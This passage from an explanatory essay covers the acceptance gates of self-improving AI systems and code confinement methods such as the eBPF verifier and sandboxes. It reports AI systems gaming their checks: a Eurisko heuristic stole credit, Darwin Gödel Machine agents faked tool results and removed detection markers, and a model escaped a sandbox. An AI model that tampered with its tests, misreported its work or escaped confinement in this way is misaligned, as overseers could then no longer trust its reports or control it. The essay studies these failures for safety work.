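1. The current version proposes a change to itself, such as a new tool, a rewritten prompt or a patch to its code.
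2. A gate tests the changed version and accepts or rejects it.
3. If the gate accepts it, the changed version replaces the current one or joins a pool of versions, and can propose further changes.

A test that approves changes is sound if it never accepts a change that fails to improve the system, and complete if it never rejects a real improvement. The self-modification loop selects for changes that pass the test, whether or not they improve the system.

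### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, saw this happen in the early 1980s. His first discovery program, AM, explored mathematics using several hundred fixed rules of thumb, or heuristics. It found prime numbers by itself, but after about 200 discoveries the share of its ideas that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets were of little use for numbers. He designed his next program, Eurisko, to improve its own heuristics as well. Eurisko gave every concept and heuristic a worth of up to 1,000 and recorded which person or heuristic had created it.

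*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how the program won a 1981 national championship in Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. Most players brought about 20 lightly armoured ships with huge guns. After some 10,000 simulated battles, Eurisko had settled on 96 ships, most slow and heavily armoured, and most of its opponents surrendered within minutes.

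During one run of Eurisko, Lenat noticed that the worth of a new heuristic kept rising. The heuristic did nothing useful. It looked for the new concepts with the highest worth and entered its own name as their creator, so it got the credit for other heuristics' discoveries. This worked because Eurisko measured success using records that the heuristics could edit.

The cheating did little harm because Eurisko could only waste computer time and Lenat read the results every morning and removed mistakes. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the Traveller win. He had less success with deeper changes. He stored the program's control code in a form that it could modify, but Lenat (1983) writes in *EURISKO* that letting it do so "has always resulted in bugs".

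### Requiring a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a much stricter test. A Gödel machine starts with one program that does its task and another that searches for proofs. It also has a utility function, which measures success, and a set of axioms describing its hardware, its code and what its designers know about its environment. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the change now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better change later, so the machine doesn't necessarily take the first improvement it finds.

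This gate is sound if the axioms are true, but it is incomplete. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a gate of this kind can miss infinitely many improvements. In the paper's simplest case, a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. To prove that a new program is better than the old one, the machine has to prove that the old one scores 0. If the old program scores 0 because it runs forever, there may be no such proof.

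A Gödel machine's proof requirement is also only as good as its utility function. If the machine had OpenAI's reversed objective, it would adopt a change only after proving that the change made its text worse by the raters' standards.

Proofs are also rarely available for real agents. A new test-running tool might help one AI model and hinder another, and nobody knows how to prove in advance which will happen.

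### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system started as a simple coding agent, made up of an AI model and some Python code that gave the model tools and instructions. It could rewrite the Python code but not the model. In each round:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
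2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and decides what feature to add.
3. It writes the feature into its code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts more tasks, up to 200 for the most promising agents.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit single lines instead of rewriting whole files, and to make several attempts and choose the best. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which that run had not used, so its improvement was not specific to SWE-bench.

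The archive accepted agents that were worse than their parents, as long as they could still edit code. The best SWE-bench agent's ancestors include two that scored lower than their parents, and a gate that accepted only improvements would have rejected them. A version of the system that always built on its latest agent did worse. Keeping a poor agent in an archive is fairly safe because nobody has to use it for real work.

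Zhang and colleagues then tried to use the same method to stop the model from inventing tool use, which it sometimes did when the record of its previous work got very long. For example, it wrote that it had run tests and that they had all passed, when it had not run any. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the record of each real tool call. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent that never imitated a tool call, and used tools whenever it called the model, would score 2.0.

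One agent scored 1.67 by filtering out some of the invented results. Another removed the markers, despite instructions not to change them, and scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. The model could still invent results, but the check could no longer detect them. Anyone choosing by score would have picked this agent over the one that had partly solved the problem.

Zhang and colleagues hid the scoring functions from the agents, and report that this kind of cheating was more common when the functions were visible. But the markers were in code the agents could edit, so the agents could alter part of the test that approved their changes. The cheating did no damage outside the experiment because the agents ran in sandboxes with time limits and people reviewed the changes.

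The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the rules for choosing parents or keeping agents. Some newer systems have fewer fixed parts. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its own tools while working on a task. That leaves less time to test a change before the agent relies on it.

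### A five-character bug in the gate

A fault in a gate is usually worse than a fault in one of the changes it tests. Suppose a system proposes 20 harmful changes and its gate catches 95% of harmful changes, so about one gets through. If the system proposes another harmful change, the gate will probably catch it. But if a bug makes the gate accept everything, all 20 get through, and the system has lost the check that might have revealed the problem.

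*MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026) describes a system that detects medical scans altered with AI, for instance to add a tumour. The underlying model stays fixed, but after each batch of 40 labelled images the system writes notes about its mistakes and small programs for analysing images. Before accepting a change, the system tests it on the same batch and then on 100 other images. Over 20 rounds, the best versions raised average accuracy on four test sets from 75.0% to 84.4%.

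For one batch of runs, the gate's scoring code had two arguments in the wrong order, a mistake of five characters. The gate should have compared each prediction with the correct label, but it read both from the wrong place, got two missing values, and counted them as a match. It therefore scored every answer as correct, with or without the proposed change. Because the gate accepted ties, it passed every proposal for a day.

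The fault was easy to overlook because the researchers' main accuracy figures came from separate code and were still right. They noticed it when a log listed 100% accuracy overall but 0% on both real and fake images, which is impossible.

One version of the system finished at 69.5% on the main test with the broken gate and at 87.0% with a working one. Chen and Feng attribute the whole 17.5-point difference to the gate, which is probably too high because the 87.0% was partly luck. When they repeated the working-gate run twice with different learning images, it scored 76.5% and 74.5%, so the three runs averaged 79.3%. Compared with that average, the bug lowered the score by about 10 points. The original detector, which never changed, scored 79.5%, so 20 rounds of unchecked self-improvement left the system 10 points worse than no self-improvement.

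A working gate can also miss harm that comes from several changes together. In another run, the gate accepted seven changes in one round, each of which had passed by itself. Together they made the system much more likely to call an image real. The final system recognised 94% of real images, up from 60% for the original detector, but only 72% of fakes, down from 99%. Overall accuracy rose to 83.0%, but accuracy counts missed fakes and false alarms equally. Whether the system improved depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

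That system did not recover in the remaining ten rounds. It scored so poorly on the gate's test images, with or without a proposed change, that no change could noticeably lower its score. Chen and Feng added a health check that discards the gate's decision unless the unchanged system reproduces at least 70% of the answers already known to be correct. They also began testing accepted changes as a group.

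Making a gate stricter can also backfire. One version, which had a limit on how many changes it could accept, accepted a harmful note in the first round. The limit then blocked changes that might have repaired the damage, and the version finished at 63.0%.

### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

Better programming would have prevented the MedForge bug, but Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate can be both sound and complete for every possible change. They use the scoring rule described above, in which a program scores 1 if it outputs 1. Suppose the current program outputs 0, and a candidate to replace it follows these steps:

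1. Run the gate on the candidate's own code, to find out whether the gate would accept it.
2. If the gate accepts it, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects it, output 1.

If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects it, the candidate scores 1 and is a real improvement, so the gate is not complete. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way.

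Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their second theorem goes further by covering a gate with an easier job, which is to pick one improvement from a list if the list contains any. Suppose the list contains one candidate, followed by endless copies of the current program. The candidate outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if it doesn't. Picking the candidate is a mistake because a program that outputs 0 is not an improvement here. Picking a copy or nothing is also a mistake, because the candidate then outputs 1 and is an improvement. The gate fails even if it can read the code that produced the list.

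Keeping the gate secret makes a candidate that defeats it harder to find, but that candidate still exists. The system may also learn to predict the gate by seeing what it accepts. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, since a person is not a fixed program, so they leave open how reliable such a gate would be.

A system that recognises tests and behaves differently in them could have much the same effect as a candidate that runs the gate's code. Mythos Preview showed signs of considering whether it was being tested.

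### Rising scores and falling performance

A perfect gate is possible if the score depends only on what a program does within a time limit. The gate can run each candidate from a finite list for that long and pick one that scores higher than the current program. The candidate that behaves well if the gate rejects it is no longer a problem, because it would run out of time before the gate finished and would score 0.

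This gate's decisions are correct for the measured score, which may differ from the true score. Moser and colleagues show how large the difference can be. In the table, a program has six tasks. The true score counts all correct answers, while the test counts only those that arrive within the time limit.

| Version | Correct and fast | Correct but slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
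| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After 1 change | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 changes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After 3 changes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each change makes one task fast and breaks another. The gate accepts all three because each raises the measured score, but the final program can do only half of what the original could. No program in the example cheats or tries to predict the gate. A programmer could cause the same problem by replacing a slow, careful search with a quick guess that is sometimes wrong.

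Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a much longer time limit. In this example, the longer test would show that the original version solves six tasks and the latest only three. The researchers don't know how fast the true score could fall if the system learned when the longer tests took place.

Every task also counts equally in both scores. If one of the three broken tasks is restoring a hospital's records from a backup, the loss could be far greater than the fall from 6 to 3 suggests.

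### Adding up the risk

Even a very accurate gate will probably make a serious mistake if it reviews enough changes. A gate that accepts 0.1% of bad changes has about a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 1,000 independent bad changes. If one proposed change in ten is bad, the risk reaches that level after about 10,000 proposals.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a system could keep improving forever without this happening. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth proposal if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the chance that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

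- Limited risk: δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … has a finite total.
- Unlimited progress: TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … grows without limit.

A gate can meet the first condition by becoming stricter over time. If δₙ = 0.001/n², for example, the total is about 0.0016, so the chance of ever accepting an unsafe change stays below 0.2%. But a stricter gate also rejects more safe changes.

Scrivens proves that this is a serious problem for a *classifier*, a gate that approves or rejects a change by measuring some of its features. The features of safe and unsafe changes usually overlap. The table shows the best any classifier can do if the two groups follow bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart.

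| Share of unsafe changes accepted | Largest possible share of safe changes accepted |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.33% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.009% |

If δₙ shrinks about as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p > 1, such as 1/n², no classifier can meet both conditions under Scrivens's assumptions. If δₙ shrinks more slowly, a classifier may be able to meet both, but progress will still be very slow.

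A *verifier* can do better by accepting only changes it can prove are safe. Suppose a robot's path stays at least 2 metres from every obstacle, and each unit of change in its settings moves the path by at most 4 metres. Any change smaller than half a unit is safe, so the verifier only has to measure the change's size. Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, counting a changed model as safe if its perplexity, a measure of its error at predicting text, stayed below twice the starting level. All 50 changes inside the permitted region were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 outside it. The region's size also depended on an estimate rather than a proven limit.

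The theorem may not apply to agents like the Darwin Gödel Machine, because it assumes that a system changes continuous numbers, such as a model's weights, whereas edits to code are discrete. It also counts every safe change that the gate accepts as progress, even those that improve nothing. A verifier could accept 500,000 tiny changes that leave the system almost unchanged.

Scrivens's risk measure has a similar weakness, because it counts bad changes without weighing them by harm. Suppose every proposal is unsafe and the gate accepts the nth with probability 0.001/n². If each accepted change does $1,000 of damage, the expected loss never exceeds $1.65, however long the system runs. But if the system's reach grows, so that the nth proposal does $1,000 × n² of damage if accepted, every proposal adds $1 to the expected loss, which reaches $1 million after a million proposals. The risk measure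 is the same in both cases.

### Failures that nobody reports

A modification can also pass every test and cause trouble later, when conditions change. The harm then depends on how soon somebody notices. A fault that costs $1,000 an hour does $1,000 of damage if it triggers an alarm after an hour, and $720,000 if it goes unnoticed for 30 days.

In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) studied whether self-improving agents notice such failures. AI agents wrote programs for five kinds of task and improved them over several rounds. They also wrote checks meant to detect when something the program relied on was no longer true. The researchers then ran each finished program without its agent and changed its environment, for example by altering what an action did or delaying some information. They counted a program as failing if it kept less than half of its original performance.

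The table shows the share of failures that each alarm missed in programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The simple rule raises an alarm if a program's successes fall below half their usual number. The general monitor learns what normal runs look like and flags anything unusual.

| Task | Program's own checks | Simple rule | General monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 52% | 7% | 5% |
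| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Adjusting the capacity of an online service | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld (compiling reports from apps) | 89% | Not available | 61% |
| Craftax (survival game) | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The general monitor raised many unnecessary alarms. In the first three tasks, it raised an alarm in more than half of the changed environments where the program still worked. In Craftax, it raised one on 68% of days when nothing had changed. The simple rule raised far fewer alarms, but it requires a program that can detect whether it has succeeded, which the AppWorld programs could not do.

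The agents could usually fix the failures, but without an alarm, nobody would have asked them to. When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 unreported failures in Seaquest, all 37 in the online service and all 55 in AppWorld.

The improvement process had given the agents little reason to write good checks, because it kept a new version only if that version did the task better. When Cao and colleagues told Codex in its instructions that only a broken check would call it back, the share of failures its new programs missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Three open-weight models still missed at least 84% of failures after being told the same thing.

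These percentages depend on which changes the researchers chose. Five changes caused 187 of the 295 failures in Seaquest, and Craftax produced only eight failures. Cao and colleagues recorded 120 predictions in advance, and 36 were wrong. The central result is more secure, because new Codex programs missed even more failures than the original programs did in both Seaquest and AppWorld.

### Old scores and rejected repairs

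Detecting a failure doesn't stop it if the faulty program keeps running. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), using programs that decide whether a user has permission to do something. AI models repeatedly edited the programs to make them cheaper to run. One way to do this is to store the fact that a user has permission and check again only when the user's access token changes.

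This shortcut was safe at first. The researchers then added a new kind of permission that someone else could withdraw without changing the user's token. A program that used the shortcut would keep letting the user in after the permission was withdrawn. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 became unsafe, although all of them had passed every earlier test. The original, slower programs were still correct.

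In a second experiment, the researchers let 48 such systems choose from archives of their own earlier programs, using selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system. When the systems chose using scores from before the rules changed, 22 kept running an unsafe program to the end of the experiment, even though each of their archives contained a correct one. When the researchers retested the archived programs under the new rules, all 48 systems switched to programs that passed. A separate set of tests found unsafe behaviour in a few of them that the main tests had missed.

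A gate can also reject every proposal and still leave a dangerous program in use, because many systems keep the current version when no proposal passes, even if that version has failed the same test. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each tried to repair the same 42 failed programs. In 14 of these 84 attempts, the gate rejected the current program and both proposed repairs. In all 14, keeping the current program left the system unsafe, and going back to the original made it safe.

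### Whether staged testing and rollback are enough

Many engineers would respond by testing each change in stages, releasing it gradually and reverting to an earlier version if something goes wrong. The theorems are about the worst possible candidates, which a team may never encounter. A gate can be useful even if it rejects some good changes, since that only slows progress.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this approach. In their main experiment, one group of systems went back to an earlier program whenever the current one failed, after checking that the earlier program passed the current tests. If no earlier program had passed, the system would have paused. These systems all finished with fully correct programs and kept most of the benefit of self-improvement, cutting running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of testing.

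Gradual release can greatly reduce the damage from a common fault. Suppose a company handles a million tasks a day, and a new version fails once in 1,000 tasks, with each failure costing $1,000. If the company used the new version for every task, failures would cost about $1 million on the first day. If it used the new version for 1% of tasks, they would cost about $10,000, and the ten or so failures would be enough for the company to notice the problem.

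The approach depends on several conditions, and this section's experiments show that they can fail. Somebody has to notice the failure, but the programs in Cao and colleagues' study often failed without raising an alarm. The earlier version must still be safe under current conditions. The system must also be unable to tamper with the tests or the saved versions, the way Eurisko's heuristic tampered with the credit records. Chen and Feng kept their scoring code and test images where their system couldn't reach them, which prevented cheating but didn't protect against the researchers' own bug.

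Going back to an earlier version restores the program, but it doesn't undo an account deletion, a password leak or a payment to a criminal. A team can reduce this problem by delaying actions that are hard to reverse, but the delay makes the system less useful.

Gradual release does much less to limit the damage from rare, severe failures. If the company's new version fails once in a million tasks and each failure costs $100 million, a one-day trial on 1% of tasks has about a 1% chance of revealing the fault, and would reveal it only after the company had lost $100 million.

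## The Linux eBPF verifier: running code from strangers

Trial runs often miss rare, severe faults, but restricting what a program can touch can limit the damage from faults that nobody has found. Linux takes this approach with eBPF, which lets users load small programs into the *kernel*, the core of the operating system that controls the memory, disks and network. A faulty program in the kernel can crash the whole computer, as CrowdStrike's Falcon software did on Windows.

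People want to run their own code in the kernel because every network packet and every file request passes through it. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that changing the kernel across a large fleet of machines takes weeks or months, partly because each machine has to restart. eBPF, part of Linux since December 2014, lets a company load a new program into the kernel of a running machine. Companies use these programs to discard floods of hostile traffic, enforce security rules and record what other software is doing.

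### How the verifier works

Before an eBPF program runs, a part of the kernel called the *verifier* checks that the program uses only the memory it is allowed to use, releases any resources it acquires, does not leak the kernel's private addresses, and finishes. It does this without working out what the program is for. The verifier also allows each type of program to call only certain kernel functions, so a packet filter may have a different set from a program that records events.

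The main steps are:

1. Map the routes through the program, and reject it if some instructions can never run or if it contains an obvious endless loop.
2. Simulate the instructions along each route. The verifier has no real input, so it tracks the range of values that each number could have.
3. At each branch, follow both routes and narrow the ranges. After the test "is x greater than 8?", x is at least 9 on one route and at most 8 on the other.
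4. Skip the rest of a route if it reaches a point where the verifier has already accepted a wider set of values.
5. Reject the program if the simulation reaches a fixed number of instructions without finishing.

The limit in the last step is one million instructions, as shown in a log in *bpf* (Sun, 2025), a proposal to other kernel developers. The verifier usually simulates every pass through a loop, so 1,000 passes of 20 instructions use 20,000 of the million. Branches inside a loop can use up the limit much faster. If each pass includes a two-way choice and the verifier can't skip any routes, there are more than a million routes after 20 passes.

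The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* includes a short program that passes. In words, it does this:

1. Find the address where a network packet starts and the address where it ends.
2. If the packet has fewer than 14 bytes, stop.
3. Read bytes 12 and 13, counting from 0.

At first, the verifier has no information about the packet's length, so it treats none of the bytes as safe to read. At step 2 it follows two routes, one where the program stops and one where the packet has at least 14 bytes, which makes bytes 0 to 13 safe. Step 3 reads two of these, so the verifier accepts the program for every possible packet. Without step 2 the verifier would reject the program, because the program would read past the end of a short packet into memory that belongs to something else.

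### A harmless program that the verifier rejects

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that stores two stack traces, which are lists of the functions a computer is in the middle of running. The program has 800 bytes of space. It writes the first trace at the beginning and the second directly after it, and limits the second to the remaining space. The second trace can never go past byte 800, but the verifier calculates that it could reach byte 1,600.

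| | Start of second trace | Longest it may be | Furthest it can reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First trace takes 0 bytes | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| First trace takes 300 bytes | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| First trace takes 800 bytes | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Verifier's calculation | 0 to 800 | 0 to 800 | 1,600 |

The verifier tracks the start and the length separately and does not record how they are related, so it allows for an impossible trace that starts at byte 800 and is 800 bytes long.

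The verifier is meant to be sound but not complete. It rejects any program that it can't show to be safe, so it also rejects some safe programs, as Pérez-Acle notes. Some of these are very simple. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives an example that does little more than add 1 to a number. The source code is correct, but the verifier rejects the program when it is compiled without optimisation.

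When the verifier rejects a safe program, programmers usually rewrite it. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 code changes that developers made for this reason. In 27 of them, the developers split up or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits.

A wrong rejection can also do serious harm. Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, describe an outage in which machines restarted and rejected valid networking programs, which cut off the network for an entire cluster. They trace such rejections to the verifier checking paths that no real run could take. Suppose the verifier has recorded that a number is exactly 15, and the program tests whether it is at most 10. An older version of the verifier could miss the contradiction and end up with a minimum of 15 and a maximum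 of 10. It then reset the range to "any value" and kept checking that path, so it might reject the program for something that could never happen. Vishwanathan and colleagues devised a quick test that detects these contradictions, and Linux has adopted part of it.

### Faults in the verifier

The guarantee holds only if the verifier and the code around it are correct. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,766 eBPF faults from 2016 to 2025. The verifier accounted for 520 of them, and the compiler, which turns accepted programs into machine code, for 222. Another 1,851 were in the code that supports programs while they run, including the kernel functions they can call. A program can pass a perfect verifier and still trigger a bug in one of these functions.

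Most of these faults were probably not serious security holes, since 88% of the records come from ordinary bug fixes. An older count in *Unleashing Unprivileged eBPF Potential with Dynamic Sandboxing* (2023) covers only publicly recorded vulnerabilities and lists 56 between 2010 and 2023, most of them in the verifier. The two counts cover different years and sources, but the difference could also mean that faults in the verifier are less common than those in the supporting code and more useful to attackers.

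One of them came from a missing entry in a list. Some kernel functions return an address, or 0 if there is none. Programs must not do arithmetic on such a result until they have checked whether it is 0, and the verifier had a list of the result types this rule covered. Linux 5.8 added a new type without adding it to the list. An attacker's program could copy a result of this type, add 1 to the copy, and then check whether the original was 0. If it was, the verifier treated the copy as 0 too, when it was really 1.

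A difference of 1 is enough to defeat the memory checks. If the verifier treats a number as 0 when it is really 1, it also treats a million times that number as 0. The program can multiply the number by a million and use the result to reach memory a million bytes away. Chen and colleagues report that attackers could use the fault to read and write whatever memory they chose.

Kernel developers disagree about how much such faults matter. *No hardware memory isolation for BPF programs* (Alden, 2026) describes a proposal by Yeoreum Yun to add a second barrier by having the processor block eBPF programs from most kernel memory. Yun pointed to several past faults in the verifier. Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains eBPF, replied, "None of them are security issues. They're just bugs." A reader's comment below the article quotes him as saying that permission to load eBPF programs is "effectively root".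 On that view, anyone able to exploit a fault already has full control of the machine and gains nothing from it.

This defence is reasonable, but it gives up much of the original aim. Linux developers have largely abandoned letting ordinary users load eBPF programs, so the programs now come mostly from software suppliers whom an administrator has chosen to trust. Another commenter points out that some machines are set up to stop even an administrator from altering the kernel, and a fault in the verifier would still be a security hole on those machines.

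A proof that the verifier is correct would settle much of this. Gbadamosi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had comprehensively checked whether the verifier's guarantees were sound, and that it changed with every release. Since then, researchers have proved that its range calculations for arithmetic and branches are sound in versions up to an early release of Linux 7.1. But those proofs assumed that at least one actual value matched the verifier's records, so they did not cover the contradictions that caused the wrong rejections.

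### Sandboxes for any code

The verifier has to predict what a program will do, whereas a sandbox can let the program run and block any forbidden action just before it happens.

*Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) introduced *software fault isolation*, which adds instructions to a program that force its memory addresses into a fixed region. Suppose a program owns addresses 5,000,000 to 5,999,999. Before every write, an added instruction keeps the last six digits of the address and changes whatever comes before them to 5 (real systems do this with binary digits). An attempt to write to 7,123,456 then lands on 5,123,456, where it may corrupt the program's own data but can't change other programs' data.

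*WebAssembly*, a format that web browsers use to run code from any site, works in a similar way. Each program gets its own block of memory and can call only the functions that the browser supplies. The browser stops the program if it tries to use memory outside its block. The stack-trace program would run normally in WebAssembly, and a version that really did write past the end of its memory would stop at that point.

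According to the Linux news site LWN, Starovoitov says the difference is that sandboxes have to handle unknown code, so they must restrict its surroundings and check it as it runs, which slows it down. An eBPF program needs almost no such checks, because the verifier has already done them. Speed matters a great deal in the kernel, and one objection to Yun's proposal was that slowing packet handling by even a few processor cycles would be unacceptable.

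A sandbox's guarantee doesn't depend on the code it runs, which is an advantage for a self-improving system. The system can rewrite itself a thousand times and still be confined to the same memory, as long as it can't change the sandbox. The eBPF verifier, by contrast, has to check every new version and may reject a safe one.

### Proofs supplied with the program

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) proposed that whoever supplies a program should also supply a proof that it follows the recipient's safety rules. The recipient checks the proof, so it doesn't have to trust the supplier. Checking is usually quick, even when the proof was very hard to find. If somebody tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the program still follows the rules.

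Sun's proposal would add this to eBPF. When the verifier can't show that a step is safe, it writes down exactly what would have to be true for the step to go wrong, and asks for a proof that this is impossible. In the stack-trace program, if s is the length of the first trace, a failure would need

0 ≤ s ≤ 800 and s + (800 − s) > 800.

The left side of the second condition is always 800, so a failure could occur only if 800 were greater than 800. The formal proof takes 33 steps, 20 of which deal only with conversions between number formats. With such proofs, the kernel could accept 403 of 512 programs it had rejected. The software that finds the proofs has more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel has to rely only on a checker of about 5,000 lines.

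The checker was only 5,000 lines long, but Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs when they tried to describe it mathematically, and some were serious. Some of its algebra rules were wrong, and it accepted some steps without checking them. The researchers forged proofs that made the kernel accept unsafe programs.

They then wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved that it accepts a proof only if the failure is impossible, that it makes no memory errors, and that its running time grows only in proportion to the size of its input. Keel was 1.3 times as fast as the old checker overall and loaded all the same real programs. The proof of Keel's correctness still assumes that the verifier specified the right condition to prove and that the C compiler works correctly.

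*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proved that an entire kernel, roughly 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification requires. Later work proved that the seL4 kernel also enforces the permissions it gives to programs. The original proof took about 20 person-years. Linux has tens of millions of lines, so proving all of it in the same way would take far more work.

The table compares the five methods.

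| Method | What it guarantees | Main assumptions | Example of harm it still allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eBPF verifier | The program uses only permitted memory and functions, and finishes | The verifier, the compiler and the kernel's functions are correct | Discarding traffic that people need |
| Software fault isolation | The program's writes and jumps stay inside its region | Every added instruction is in place and the program can't skip it | Running forever, or returning a wrong answer |
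| WebAssembly | The program uses only its own memory and the functions supplied to it | The software running it is correct | Deleting files with a function supplied for that purpose |
| Proof-carrying code | The program follows the stated rules | The rules, the checker and the description of the machine are correct | Anything the rules leave out |
| seL4 | The kernel follows its specification, including its permissions | The hardware and start-up code work as described | Misuse of any permission a program has |

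The last column can include severe harm. Gbadamosi and colleagues use as their main example a real eBPF program that discards all incoming UDP traffic, a common type of network traffic. The verifier is right to accept the program, because it can't damage the kernel. On a machine that never uses UDP, it would have no noticeable effect. On most office computers, it would block the replies that turn website names into addresses, and the internet would seem to stop working.

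### How far this carries to AI

All of these methods can confine AI-written code without anyone having to understand it. They are less useful for judging the model itself, because the harm comes from what people and other systems do with its output. A neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic in its own memory, so it could meet every guarantee in the table and still write an email that persuades an engineer to shut down a power station.

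When the permitted actions are limited in number and their harms simply add up, there is an upper limit on the damage:

total harm ≤ number of permitted actions × worst harm from one action

For the payment system in an earlier section, the worst case is 50 payments × $100 = $5,000 a day. An agent that may send 50 emails a day has the same limit on count, but nobody can put a maximum on the harm from each email, because its effect depends on who reads it and what they can do. A sandbox that limits the number of actions therefore bounds severity only if each permitted action has a known worst case.

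A useful agent also needs permissions that could let it do harm. An agent that repairs a company's database must be able to change it, and so could ruin it. The owner can limit the worst possible damage by giving the agent a copy or letting it change only one table, but these restrictions also prevent some of the repairs. The verifier involves the same trade-off, since it rejects some harmless programs along with the dangerous ones.

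Confinement also has to withstand a program that looks for a way out. Claude Mythos Preview escaped from a sandbox when a tester asked it to, and a model that is good at finding weaknesses might well have found some of the 13 bugs in the old proof checker. Proofs like Keel's are more valuable against such models because they rule out certain kinds of bug instead of making them harder to find. They would not have prevented Anthropic's accidental break-ins, in which the people setting up the exercise had left an internet connection open.

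### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed extending proofs from a program's memory to its effects on the world. Their approach has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

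Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second, and the specification is that it must never hit a person who is standing still. According to the world model, the robot takes half a second to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It travels 1 metre while reacting and another 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre while braking. A verifier could prove that the robot is safe if the robot always starts reacting when the person is at least 2 metres ahead.

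If the floor is wet and the brakes are half as effective, braking takes 2 metres instead of 1. The robot then needs 3 metres in total to stop, so it hits a person 2 metres away at about 1.4 metres per second. The proof is correct, but the world model did not include wet floors. The designers could assume the floor is always wet, but the robot would then have to stop for people it could safely have approached more closely.

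The specification is harder to get right than the braking distance. "Do not write past byte 800" is exact, and a computer can check it. Harm to people has no comparably exact definition, and designers who list particular harms may leave some out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem suggests that an optimiser may then sacrifice whatever is missing from the list. For example, a robot that must never hit anyone might still block a fire exit.

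Supporters can answer that a specification can be worth having without covering every harm. A proof that a system will never exceed a certain dose or release a certain chemical would rule out specific disasters. This argument is convincing for machines with a narrow job and a few well-understood dangers, but much less so for a general-purpose assistant, because nobody can list in advance what people will ask it to do.

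The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into a programme along these lines, directed by Dalrymple. In the June 2025 version of their paper, Bloomfield and Rushby still called proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI "speculative". Proofs have since become more practical, as AI models can now find difficult mathematical proofs, and Keel shows that a small, proved checker can decide whether to accept a proof from an untrusted source. But the eBPF work relies on an exact description of a computer's arithmetic, and getting better at finding proofs does not provide an equally exact description of a hospital or a city.

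### Guarding AI with simpler parts

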